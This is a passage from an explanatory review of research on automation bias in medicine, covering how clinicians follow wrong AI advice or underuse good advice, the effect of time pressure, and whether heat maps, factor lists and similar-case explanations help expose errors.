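The fall of 60 percentage points overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it compares mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, and correct suggestions presumably helped. The published comparison does not include readings without suggestions, but suppose inexperienced radiologists reading alone would have scored 65% on both sets. Wrong advice would then have lowered their score by 45 points, and correct advice would have raised it by 15.

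The simulated AI also limits what the experiment can show about real tools. Its error rate of 30% in the main set was high, and the researchers chose where the errors fell. A real tool's mistakes may cluster on images that radiologists also find difficult, which would make them harder to catch. But radiologists who met so many bad suggestions had more reason than usual to become suspicious, and their readings did not affect patient care. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing. The mammogram experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced specialists, but it is not a reliable guide to how often this happens in a working clinic.

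### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may be at work in the same decision.

Clinicians come to trust a tool that has given them correct advice. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. Some of this trust is reasonable. If a tool has been right about 98 of the last 100 patients, a doctor who checks every answer will spend most of that effort confirming correct ones. But a good record with one group of patients may not carry over to another. A model can give a confident wrong answer about a patient unlike those in its training data, and the doctor would have no warning from her past experience with the tool. The ten correct suggestions in Dratsch's experiment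 may have built trust in the same way, but every radiologist saw them, so we can't tell from the experiment how much they mattered.

Checking an automated answer also takes effort, and Lyell and Coiera call this difficulty verification complexity. To confirm a predicted risk of sepsis, a doctor may need blood results, a history and several hours. Human factors researchers had mostly linked automation bias to people doing several things at once, as pilots do, but Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify. The prescribing experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because more complex tasks did not produce more automation bias. Perhaps the more complex prescriptions were not much harder to check, or participants had stopped checking the simple ones too.

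Anchoring works differently, because a number seen early can pull the final judgement towards it even if the person then examines the evidence carefully. Rosbach's team modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the participant's earlier estimate and the AI's figure, and the two had similar influence (0.55 and 0.44). The AI's influence was weaker, but still present, when its figure was further from the truth than the participant's own.

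That pattern fits anchoring but does not prove it. Participants could not know which of the AI's figures were bad, and someone who sensibly averages two opinions will sometimes include a poor one. The participants and the AI were also judging the same tissue, so a second look without AI would probably have moved estimates towards the AI's figure when that figure was accurate. A clearer test would show some participants a number they know is random. If their estimates still moved towards it, sensible averaging could not be the reason.

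The last proposed cause is diffused responsibility, in which the clinician comes to feel that the decision is partly the software's. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, says that people mentally hand over the task and become less vigilant than they would be alone. The experimental evidence for this comes mostly from aviation. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. In another simulation, crews were as prone to it as people working alone. This suggests that hospitals may not be able to count on a colleague to catch the error, although the intensive care doctors in Nagendran's simulation did seem to use second opinions well. A colleague is probably a better check if they have not seen the AI's answer.

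These causes call for different remedies. If the main cause is anchoring, asking clinicians to check more carefully will help less than having them record a judgement before the advice appears. If it is the effort of checking, the tool should make the relevant evidence easy to find. Goddard and colleagues list training and emphasising the user's accountability among the measures that reduce automation bias. These measures would make most sense if the cause were misplaced trust or diffused responsibility.

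### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience seemed to help in the mammogram experiment. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, probably because they had a firmer answer of their own. But the most experienced still got more than half of those mammograms wrong, so a hospital cannot rely on seniority as its safeguard.

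Rosbach and colleagues found a weaker pattern in pathology. They sorted participants into four bands, from less than five years' experience to more than 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each higher band, or about 0.18 from the lowest to the highest. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners. Rosbach and colleagues note that lower reliance does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because the measure also counts movement towards correct advice. They warn that experienced staff may underuse a good tool.

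In one experiment, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. The second association could mean that confidence makes people accept the advice, or that agreeing with the AI makes them confident. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when the AI was present. If the advice itself produces some of a clinician's certainty, that certainty is a doubtful guide to whether she needs to check.

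Some evidence also suggests that experience makes little difference. In a secondary analysis of a large radiology experiment, Yu and colleagues (2024) could not use radiologists' characteristics or unaided performance to predict who would benefit from AI. PSQH describes the evidence on experience as conflicting, since familiarity with a technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information.

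Findings on experience may conflict partly because the word covers both clinical practice and use of the tool. A senior radiologist who has read mammograms for years has the knowledge to recognise a wrong suggestion, but if she has also spent years using a tool that is usually right, she has less reason to look for one. It is hard to predict which effect will matter more. Most experiments recruit people who are new to the tool, so they can measure only the effect of clinical experience.

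Knowing about AI does not fully protect physicians either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Too little weight on good advice

Even a hospital worried about automation bias would be wrong to treat every fall in reliance on AI as progress, as the experiment that Yu's team reanalysed shows. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

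The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. They paid attention to its prediction when they could see it, and the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer per patient. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, improved their accuracy by about 4%.

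On average, the AI made no difference to radiologists' performance, but it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped when they were unsure themselves, but made them do worse when they were already confident that the patient did not have the disease.

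Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. In a 2023 draft with 180 radiologists, they estimated a weight of 0.29 on the AI's evidence and 1.10 on the radiologist's own. A weight of 1 here means using the evidence correctly, unlike in weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the answer completely. At 0.29, a prediction that should multiply the odds of disease by eight multiplies them by only about 1.8 (8 to the power of 0.29).

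The second mistake is to treat the AI's output as an independent opinion. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and thinks pneumonia is possible. The AI analyses the same X-ray and also reports possible pneumonia, so she becomes more certain. But both judgements may rest on the same shadow, in which case she has counted it twice.

Agarwal's team proved that, within their model, someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight will never do worse on average for having seen its advice. She moves in the right direction but stops too soon. Double counting can move her too far or in the wrong direction, which helps explain the losses when the AI was uncertain. Underweighting alone could not have produced those losses.

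These findings can be reconciled with those of Dratsch's team, whose radiologists seemed to follow the AI into error. Dratsch's team supplied ready-made answers and planted errors among them, while Agarwal's supplied probabilities from a working model and estimated how much weight radiologists gave them overall. A radiologist could give a model too little weight across a year's cases and still follow it into a mistake in a single case. Neither experiment establishes how radiologists use AI in general, and Agarwal and colleagues have circulated theirs as a working paper without peer review.

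Relying less on a tool can leave a doctor making fewer right decisions. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree about 20 patients, and the tool is right about 14 of them. If she always follows the tool, she corrects 14 mistakes and makes six new ones, a net gain of eight right decisions. After a warning about automation bias, she follows it in only half of these cases, chosen no better than at random, so she corrects seven mistakes and makes three. Her negative consultations have halved, but so has her net gain, from eight to four. To improve, she would have to reject more of the six wrong answers without rejecting as many of the 14 right ones. An explanation or a change of display should therefore be judged by the same standard, with results reported separately for right and wrong advice.

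Agarwal and colleagues argue, more radically, that unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the team, and the physician Eric Topol made a similar case for separate roles in a 2025 editorial. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Rajpurkar describes the present position as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separating the roles is easier for X-rays than for deterioration alerts, because after an alert someone still has to go to the patient's bed and decide what to do.

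## What time pressure changes

With only about a minute to respond to an alert, the ward doctor may follow the software more readily or fall back on her own judgement, and in either case she may skip the explanation. Few experiments have tested these possibilities with clinicians. In the most detailed one, a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants judged the same images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with it.

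### A ten-second limit

Each participant judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) explain this limit in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, which appears to be a separate analysis of the same sessions. They first calculated that a person needs about seven seconds to enter an estimate, but people in a trial run found that too short. They settled on ten seconds, the average time per image of the fastest person in that trial. The software blurred the image and the AI's panel after seven and a half seconds, but participants could still submit an answer after the countdown ended.

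The AI's panel always included an explanation. It showed one typical tumour cell and one typical non-tumour cell from the image, and participants could move a slider to mark every cell the AI had detected. In the timed half, they had seven and a half seconds to take in the tissue, the AI's estimate and this explanation.

| Result | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
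| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate in the team's model | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight of the participant's first estimate in the model | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The time limit increased the average error by 1.7 percentage points when participants worked alone and by 0.5 when they had the AI, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). If the AI does reduce the harm done by time pressure, that is a good argument for giving it to pathologists who are short of time. Even participants' hurried estimates with the AI were closer to the truth than their unhurried ones without it. The AI round always came second, though, so practice may explain part of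 the improvement.

Wrong advice overturned a right answer about 7% of the time both with and without the time limit. But the counts were small, and a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the true rate could have risen from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it. Rosbach and colleagues also suggest that they may have had too few cases to see an effect.

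The errors in those cases were larger under the time limit, and stronger reliance on the AI could be one reason. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 20%, a pathologist's first estimate is 15% and the AI's is 60%. Moving 41% of the way towards the AI's estimate takes her to about 33%, and moving 48% of the way takes her to about 37%. Both estimates are on the wrong side of the 25% cut-off, so each counts as one negative consultation, but 37% is further from the truth.

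In the example, the extra reliance adds about three points of error, whereas the measured difference was more than eight. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, report that reliance within the negative consultations rose by a similar amount, from 0.58 to 0.65. Chance could easily account for the rest of the difference. The errors varied widely, and if the 38 cases are treated as independent, the error under the time limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points smaller to 21 points larger. The team reported averages for this result without a significance test, so it justifies running a larger experiment but supports little else.

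The evidence for higher reliance across all the judgements is stronger (p = 0.017), but the two-week gap makes it hard to interpret. The measure of reliance ignores direction, so random changes between the two rounds can look like reliance. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and she ignores it. If her second estimate differs from her first by 5 points in either direction, the formula gives an average reliance of 0.21. If she is rushed and the difference is 10 points, it gives 0.38. The measured reliance rises only because her estimates are less consistent.

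The team's model, which accounts for the direction in which people changed their estimates, also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the time limit. But participants had made their first estimates of the timed images in a hurry too. A hurried estimate is a poorer guide to what the same person will say two weeks later, with or without an AI, so the model would tend to give it less weight anyway. To separate this effect from greater reliance on the AI, researchers would need a group that judged the images twice without AI, with and without the countdown.

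Even if reliance did rise, that may have been sensible. The countdown made participants less accurate but did not affect the AI, which gave them a reason to put more weight on its advice. But a hurried person may give more weight to all advice, including advice she would have rejected with another minute to think.

The countdown also differs from the pressure of a working day. Rosbach's team point out that pathologists usually have a pile of specimens to get through rather than a time limit on each one. They can spend five seconds on an easy image and two minutes on a hard one, but the experiment allowed ten seconds for each. The task was a single visual estimate with no clinical background, whereas a doctor responding to a deterioration alert has to combine several kinds of information and can ask a nurse to look at the patient first.

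### When the clinician and the AI make the same mistake

Negative consultations exclude cases in which the clinician was wrong from the start. The AI may still lead her to harm the patient in those cases, because wrong advice that matches her wrong answer can make her more confident in it. Researchers call this false confirmation. For example, if the true share of tumour cells is 30% and a pathologist estimates 45%, an AI estimate of 50% is too close to hers to prompt a second look.

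In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues examined final answers that were off by more than five points. When the participant's first estimate was within 15 points of the AI's and both erred in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the participant's own had 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's and 0.47 for the participant's. Participants were also more confident when the AI's estimate had been close to their own (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24).

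The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. A case counted as agreement only if the final answer erred in the same direction as the AI, but the team did not apply this filter to the other cases. The agreement group therefore excluded participants who saw a similar wrong estimate and moved past the truth in the other direction. When two estimates are close together, their influence is also hard to separate. The difference in confidence could also arise without bias, since most people would feel surer after a second opinion that matched their own.

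The team expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse but concluded that it did the opposite. They measured how strongly the initial gap between the AI's estimate and the participant's answer predicted the gap that remained at the end. The coefficient was 0.65 without the time limit and 0.56 with it. They suggest that hurried people accept the AI's advice whether or not it fits their own view, so automation bias displaces confirmation bias.

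A simpler explanation for the lower coefficient is the rise in reliance on the AI. If people always moved 40% of the way towards the AI, 60% of the gap would remain whatever its size, and the coefficient would be about 0.6 without any confirmation bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* acknowledges this problem, which the comparison of weights was meant to address, but does not report that comparison separately for timed and untimed images. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that time pressure protects against false confirmation.

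### Why experiments on time pressure disagree

Studies of other tasks have found that time pressure can increase or decrease reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rice and colleagues (2008) in which people relied on automation more under time limits, and one by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which they relied on it less. They also cite mixed results on anchoring. Time limits kept people closer to an AI's figure when they predicted students' performance, but had no significant effect on anchoring when consumers judged prices.

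In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of time pressure on paid online participants, not clinicians. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they used a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien based on its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation and a short explanation with the puzzle, while others had to give their own answer first. The timed version showed a 60-second clock for each puzzle, but participants could run over.

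In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. When they saw the advice with the puzzle, they accepted wrong or inferior advice 51% of the time in untimed blocks and 56% in timed ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). People stayed fast in untimed blocks that followed timed ones, so in the second experiment each of 316 people worked either timed or untimed for the whole 20 minutes. This time, over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle was significantly higher under time pressure (p = 0.008).

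Some of this over-reliance may have been a reasonable way to save time. The researchers counted a volunteer as over-relying if she accepted the inferior medicine, which still treated the alien and earned half marks. Under time pressure in the second experiment, volunteers who saw the advice with the puzzle were faster than those who had to answer before seeing it, and about as accurate. A clinician may face the same trade-off when a recommended antibiotic is adequate but not the best choice. The experiment is weaker evidence about advice that would injure the patient.

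The lasting effect of time pressure may matter more for hospitals than the rise in over-reliance. If clinicians behave like these volunteers, those who learn to use a tool on busy shifts may keep skimming its output on quiet ones. Tests that introduce the tool in a quiet office would then overstate how carefully people use it later. Nobody seems to have tested this with clinicians, and a habit formed over a few minutes of puzzles may not last from one shift to the next.

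The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on when it occurs. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make the final decision. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of having longer to study the problem depended on the task. Participants generally stuck to their first answers, so they may have needed the extra time to change their minds.

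This could help explain why the findings conflict. Time pressure should increase reliance when the advice is there from the start, because accepting it is usually quickest, and reduce reliance when the person has already reached an answer, because keeping that answer is quicker. If so, the ward doctor is at greater risk of over-reliance when the alert is the first she hears of a patient's decline. If she examined him ten minutes earlier and thought he looked well, the greater risk may be that she dismisses a correct alert. This explanation fits the puzzle experiment and Cao's results, but no experiment has tested it with clinical alerts.

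### What explanations cost in time

Hospitals often buy AI tools partly to save time, but reading explanations can use up the time saved, which may be small. In *AI workflow external validation and development in eye disease diagnosis* (2025), 24 clinicians initially took about 39.8 seconds per patient without AI and 10.3 seconds less with it. In later rounds, the saving was between 6.9 and 8.6 seconds. An explanation that took ten seconds to read would cancel nearly all of the initial saving and make the later rounds slower than working without AI.

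*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports a test in which optometrists decided which patients to refer for possible glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Those who received only the AI's recommendation finished significantly faster than those who worked alone. Those who also received one of two kinds of explanation took about as long as those without AI, which the researchers attributed to the additional text and graphics. The extra time suggests that the optometrists were reading the explanations.

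The extra time was greater in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), in which eight participants marked arousals, or brief disturbances of sleep, in sleep recordings. The median session took about twice as long with a transparent version of the AI as with one that gave no reasons. Sessions also took about twice as long when participants used the AI to check their own work instead of starting from its suggestions. The slowest combination, a transparent AI used as a check, produced the most accurate counts.

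The researchers consider the extra time justified, and report that some participants using the transparent version became as fast as the fastest users of the other version. Several seemed to consult the explanations only when they needed them. This is encouraging for desk work that can be finished later, but less relevant to an alert that interrupts a ward round. Six of the eight participants preferred to start with the AI's suggestions, citing speed and confidence, even though the slower method gave better results.

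Not every tool with explanations slows people down. In the AICare sessions with kidney specialists and obstetricians, Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in average time per case with and without the tool (p = 0.774). Junior clinicians were about 32% faster with it, although there were too few of them to be sure. But the study compared the complete tool with no tool at all, so time saved by the predictions could have offset time spent on the explanations.

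For *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) interviewed ophthalmologists about ways to stop an AI's first suggestion from swaying them. The doctors considered efficiency as important as accuracy, and one said that "often you consciously compromise". Two objected that they would have to spend longer examining every retinal image, when the AI's colour labels already gave them a quick overview. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) investigates how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, accuracy and workflow in both diagnosis and treatment. Treatment matters because a doctor who saves time on a diagnosis may lose it again when she has to justify what to do next.

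### Whether reading is worth the time

A clinician who skips an explanation may be making a reasonable choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat engagement with an explanation as a weighing of costs and benefits, in which people make the effort if they expect it to pay off. The cost is mainly time and concentration. The benefit depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often reading would reveal an error that the clinician would otherwise have missed:

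time per error caught = reading time / (share of advice that is wrong × share of those errors that reading exposes)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of a tool's advice is wrong, reading the explanation exposes one error in five, and each reading takes 30 seconds. A doctor who read 100 explanations would spend 50 minutes and catch one of five errors. Changing any of these assumptions could change the result substantially.

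| Illustrative case | Readings per error caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 100 | 50 minutes |
| Each reading takes 5 seconds | 100 | About 8 minutes |
| Reading exposes three errors in five | About 33 | About 17 minutes |
| Only 1% of the advice is wrong | 500 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Spending fifty minutes reading 500 explanations to catch one error is a good use of a doctor's time if it prevents a fatal overdose, but a poor one if it prevents an unnecessary blood test. A more accurate tool makes the reading less worthwhile, because the doctor has to read more explanations to find each error. She will also find it harder to stay attentive when 499 of the 500 change nothing.

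Time pressure makes it harder for a doctor to spare those 30 seconds to read an explanation. On a quiet evening she may not miss them, but if a second patient is deteriorating down the corridor, the delay could do real harm. She loses the time immediately, while reading the explanation rarely helps, and when it does, she may never learn that she prevented anything.

Reading selectively can save time. Suppose the doctor reads only the 20 explanations that accompany advice she doubts, and three of the five errors are among them. She spends ten minutes and catches 0.6 errors on average, or one for every 17 minutes of reading. That is a third of the time per error that reading everything takes, but she catches fewer errors overall.

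The calculation also has to include any harm the explanations do. If reading them leads the doctor to reject correct advice once in every 200 cases, she makes one extra mistake for every two errors she catches. Reading 200 explanations then prevents a net total of one error, and the reading time per error avoided doubles to 100 minutes.

This account treats reading as a deliberate choice, which is only partly true. A clinician rarely knows how often a tool is wrong for patients like hers, and she can't know how useful an explanation is until she reads it. Anchoring may also influence her before she chooses whether to read. Still, the account is a better guide to design than the assumption that clinicians who skip explanations are careless. If it is right, telling busy staff to read more will achieve little unless the explanations become quicker to read or make errors easier to spot.

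### Time limits and explanations together

Researchers would have to vary both the time available and the explanation to find out whether explanations still help busy clinicians. No experiment found so far has done this with clinicians. Rosbach's pathologists saw an explanation whenever they saw the AI's estimate, and Swaroop's volunteers also received the advice and the reason together. The closest match is *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which covers time limits, incentives and different types of explanation, but its task was to identify spam reviews.

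The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes a related test in which clinicians used a breast cancer tool and its visual explanations under realistic time constraints. The clinicians often found the explanations hard to interpret. This result does not show whether the time constraints caused the difficulty, since the same clinicians might also have struggled with more time.

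A suitable experiment would assign clinicians to one of four groups, with or without explanations and with or without time pressure, and give all of them some wrong recommendations. The main outcome would be how many more wrong recommendations clinicians reject when they see explanations, and whether time pressure reduces that number. If explanations help clinicians reject 15 more wrong recommendations out of 100 without time pressure but only two more with it, tests without time pressure would be a poor basis for using explanations on a ward.

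Such an experiment would need many participants, because with equal groups, detecting a change in an explanation's benefit takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found that studies of clinical explanations typically had fewer than 25 clinicians, and that explanations often added to their mental workload. Having each clinician work under every condition could reduce the number needed, but time pressure might then affect their later work without a clock, since people in the puzzle experiment who had worked against a clock kept hurrying after it was gone.

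## Whether heat maps, factor lists and similar cases expose wrong advice

An explanation can help a clinician catch wrong advice only if it shows some noticeable sign of the error. Heat maps, factor lists and similar past cases may not do this, because software derives all three from the model's own workings, using the same procedure whether the prediction is right or wrong.

### How software produces the explanations

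A computer stores a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values, which a neural network turns into a number such as a 0.80 probability of pneumonia. Saliency, a common method for making heat maps, calculates how much that number would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening one pixel would move the output by 0.02, and brightening another by the same amount would move it by 0.001, the first pixel counts 20 times as much. The software converts these values into colours, usually scaled so that the strongest area in the image is red, and lays them over the X-ray.

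Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that a saliency map shows where the model was sensitive but not what it found there. A red patch over the lower left lung could mean pneumonia, fluid or a tumour, so if the model mistakes fluid for pneumonia, the patch will still be in a sensible place. Scaling the colours within each image also produces a red patch when the model is barely sure of anything. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which many saliency methods produced maps that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain. Such a map could look reasonable by following the outlines of the ribs and lungs, whatever the model had learned.

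A factor list usually starts from Shapley values, which in principle require the software to try every combination of inputs. A model with 31 inputs has more than two billion combinations, so software generally samples some or uses a mathematical shortcut. It then ranks the inputs by the size of their values and displays the top few. The values add up to the prediction by design, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

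In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) checked whether their software's explanations matched its predictions of which Covid-19 patients needed to be in hospital. They deliberately chose 50 cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and the Shapley explanations matched the predictions in all 50. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model when the model is wrong. If the list for an 84-year-old man reads "age, cough, raised inflammation marker", every item may be true of him and he may still be well enough to go home.

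Similar-case explanations show the clinician earlier cases that resemble the current one. The software that Nicolson's team tested estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image by matching parts of the image to parts of its training images. It can then show the clinician a similar training image, such as one of a 30-week fetus. The clinician can judge the resemblance herself, but the software may have matched the images on features she would never use.

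### Heat maps that pointed outside the lungs

In the largest of these experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians advice from models with a built-in fault. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, blood results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) was a cause.

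The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made the rest. Roughly half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the figures below are calculated from the published changes from that baseline.

| Source of the advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
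|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that had learned to predict a patient's age but that researchers presented as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs. This gave clinicians a visible reason to distrust the advice, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

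The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the researchers calculated accuracy as correct diagnoses divided by all assessments. With three assessments per patient, the 11.3-point drop in accuracy with the biased model means about one extra wrong diagnosis for every three patients. Adding heat maps recovered 2.3 points, or about one diagnosis for every 14 or 15 patients, though this gain could be due to chance.

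Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. Their data support a slightly weaker claim, because the margin of error for the heat maps' effect runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, and a 7.2-point gain would recover well over half of the lost accuracy. Even that gain would have left accuracy at about 69%, so these clinicians would still have done better without the biased model. The heat maps also improved accuracy about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased one. If clinicians had been using them to spot bad reasoning, the improvement should have been much larger with the biased model.

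It is unclear why they missed the fault. They may not have noticed the highlighted bones, or may not have realised what the highlighting meant. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and "what the explanation is communicating". A doctor who thinks the colours mark disease could be puzzled by a bright collarbone, whereas one who knows they mark whatever influenced the model would be alarmed. Training might help with heat maps like these, but it would do little when the model's output is based on the right area and is still wrong.

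### Factor lists and glaucoma referrals

In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that factor lists could make matters worse. They asked 87 optometrists whether patients with glaucoma should see a specialist within three months, within three to 12 months, or not yet. The AI predicted whether and when each patient would need eye surgery, which the researchers used as a measure of urgency. Optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with the AI. The researchers chose cases so that the AI alone would be right 80% of the time. On a separate set of patients, its two models scored 77% and 71%.

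The preprint of the same study, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, reports results for each format. Each optometrist first assessed five patients alone. They then assessed five with only the AI's recommendation, five with a list of the three most influential factors, and five with a scorecard that converted the patient's measurements into points. In each set assessed with AI, one of the five recommendations was wrong.

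| Result | Alone | Recommendation only | Factor list | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Correct recommendations accepted (calculated) | – | 71% | 75% | 78% |

The differences in accuracy among the three AI formats could be due to chance, but the factor list significantly increased acceptance of the wrong recommendation (p = 0.02). Of the 87 optometrists, about 67 (77%) accepted it without an explanation and about 80 (92%) accepted it with the list. Acceptance with the scorecard was 85%, which was not significantly different from either figure.

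The bottom two rows show that optometrists accepted about 0.3 more recommendations in every set of five when they saw the factor list. About half of those extra recommendations were wrong, even though only one in five was wrong overall. The list seems to have made optometrists more likely to accept any recommendation, without helping them tell which ones were wrong. This effect is not visible in the average in the top row, which on its own would suggest that factor lists are harmless and perhaps slightly useful.

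The optometrists also accepted wrong advice at least as readily as correct advice in every format. The type of error helps explain this. Three of the AI's four errors were false alarms, and optometrists working alone already overstated the urgency in 49% of the cases where it was possible to do so, so the AI's mistakes often agreed with their own inclination. The factor list in the preprint's example contains an uneven visual field, a thin layer of nerve fibres in the retina and a low overall visual field score. These are familiar signs of glaucoma, which all the patients had, so such a list would look convincing whether a patient needed surgery next month or not at all.

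The 92% warrants caution because each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per format, and "wrong" meant that the advice did not match the date of surgery in the patient's records. An optometrist who refers a doubtful case to a specialist early may be practising sensibly, even if the patient never has an operation. Some of the acceptances may therefore have been sound decisions, but that does not explain why optometrists accepted wrong advice more often with the list.

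Optometrists' preferences did not show which format was safest. More than half liked the scorecard best, and 31% preferred the factor list. Only 2% preferred the AI without explanations, although optometrists had rejected the most errors when using it.

Bergomi's study found similar acceptance among ten hospital clinicians in Pavia, Italy. Each reviewed ten patients with Covid-19 and saw three explanations of each prediction: a Shapley chart, a decision tree and a diagram of a probabilistic model called a Bayesian network. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong but not that half of them were. They agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, so even if they accepted all five correct ones, they also accepted an average of 3.6 of the five wrong ones, or 72%.

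Bergomi and colleagues see a risk that explanations encourage over-reliance, but their study had no group without explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often with predictions alone. The wrong predictions also came last, after five correct ones had given the clinicians reason to trust the software. Some may also have been borderline cases, because the study treated the hospital's decisions during the pandemic as the correct answers. Still, reading the explanations carefully was evidently not enough to expose wrong predictions. Two clinicians who thought aloud spent more than a minute per patient on the three explanations, and both agreed with nine predictions out of ten.

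### Similar cases and marked tumours

The average result for similar cases is mildly encouraging. The ten clinicians in Nicolson's experiment, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They did this once alone, once with the AI's estimate and once with the estimate plus similar images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The last improvement was not significant, and the similar images always came third, so practice could have produced it.

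The clinicians differed so much that the average describes few of them. One agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every prediction both before and after seeing the similar images. Some clinicians became more accurate with explanations and others became less accurate. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

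Clinicians who found the explanations helpful, when asked after the final round, tended to improve (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). In the intensive care simulation, by contrast, Nagendran and colleagues found no link between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how much they looked at it. Perhaps people can judge the helpfulness of an image comparison more easily than that of a text summary of past cases. But a hospital could use such ratings only after staff had tried the tool, and ten participants are too few to establish the link.

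Clinicians took 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with similar images as explanations, a difference of about 14% that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that explanations add no time, because the times varied widely and a sample of ten could easily miss a real delay of two or three seconds.

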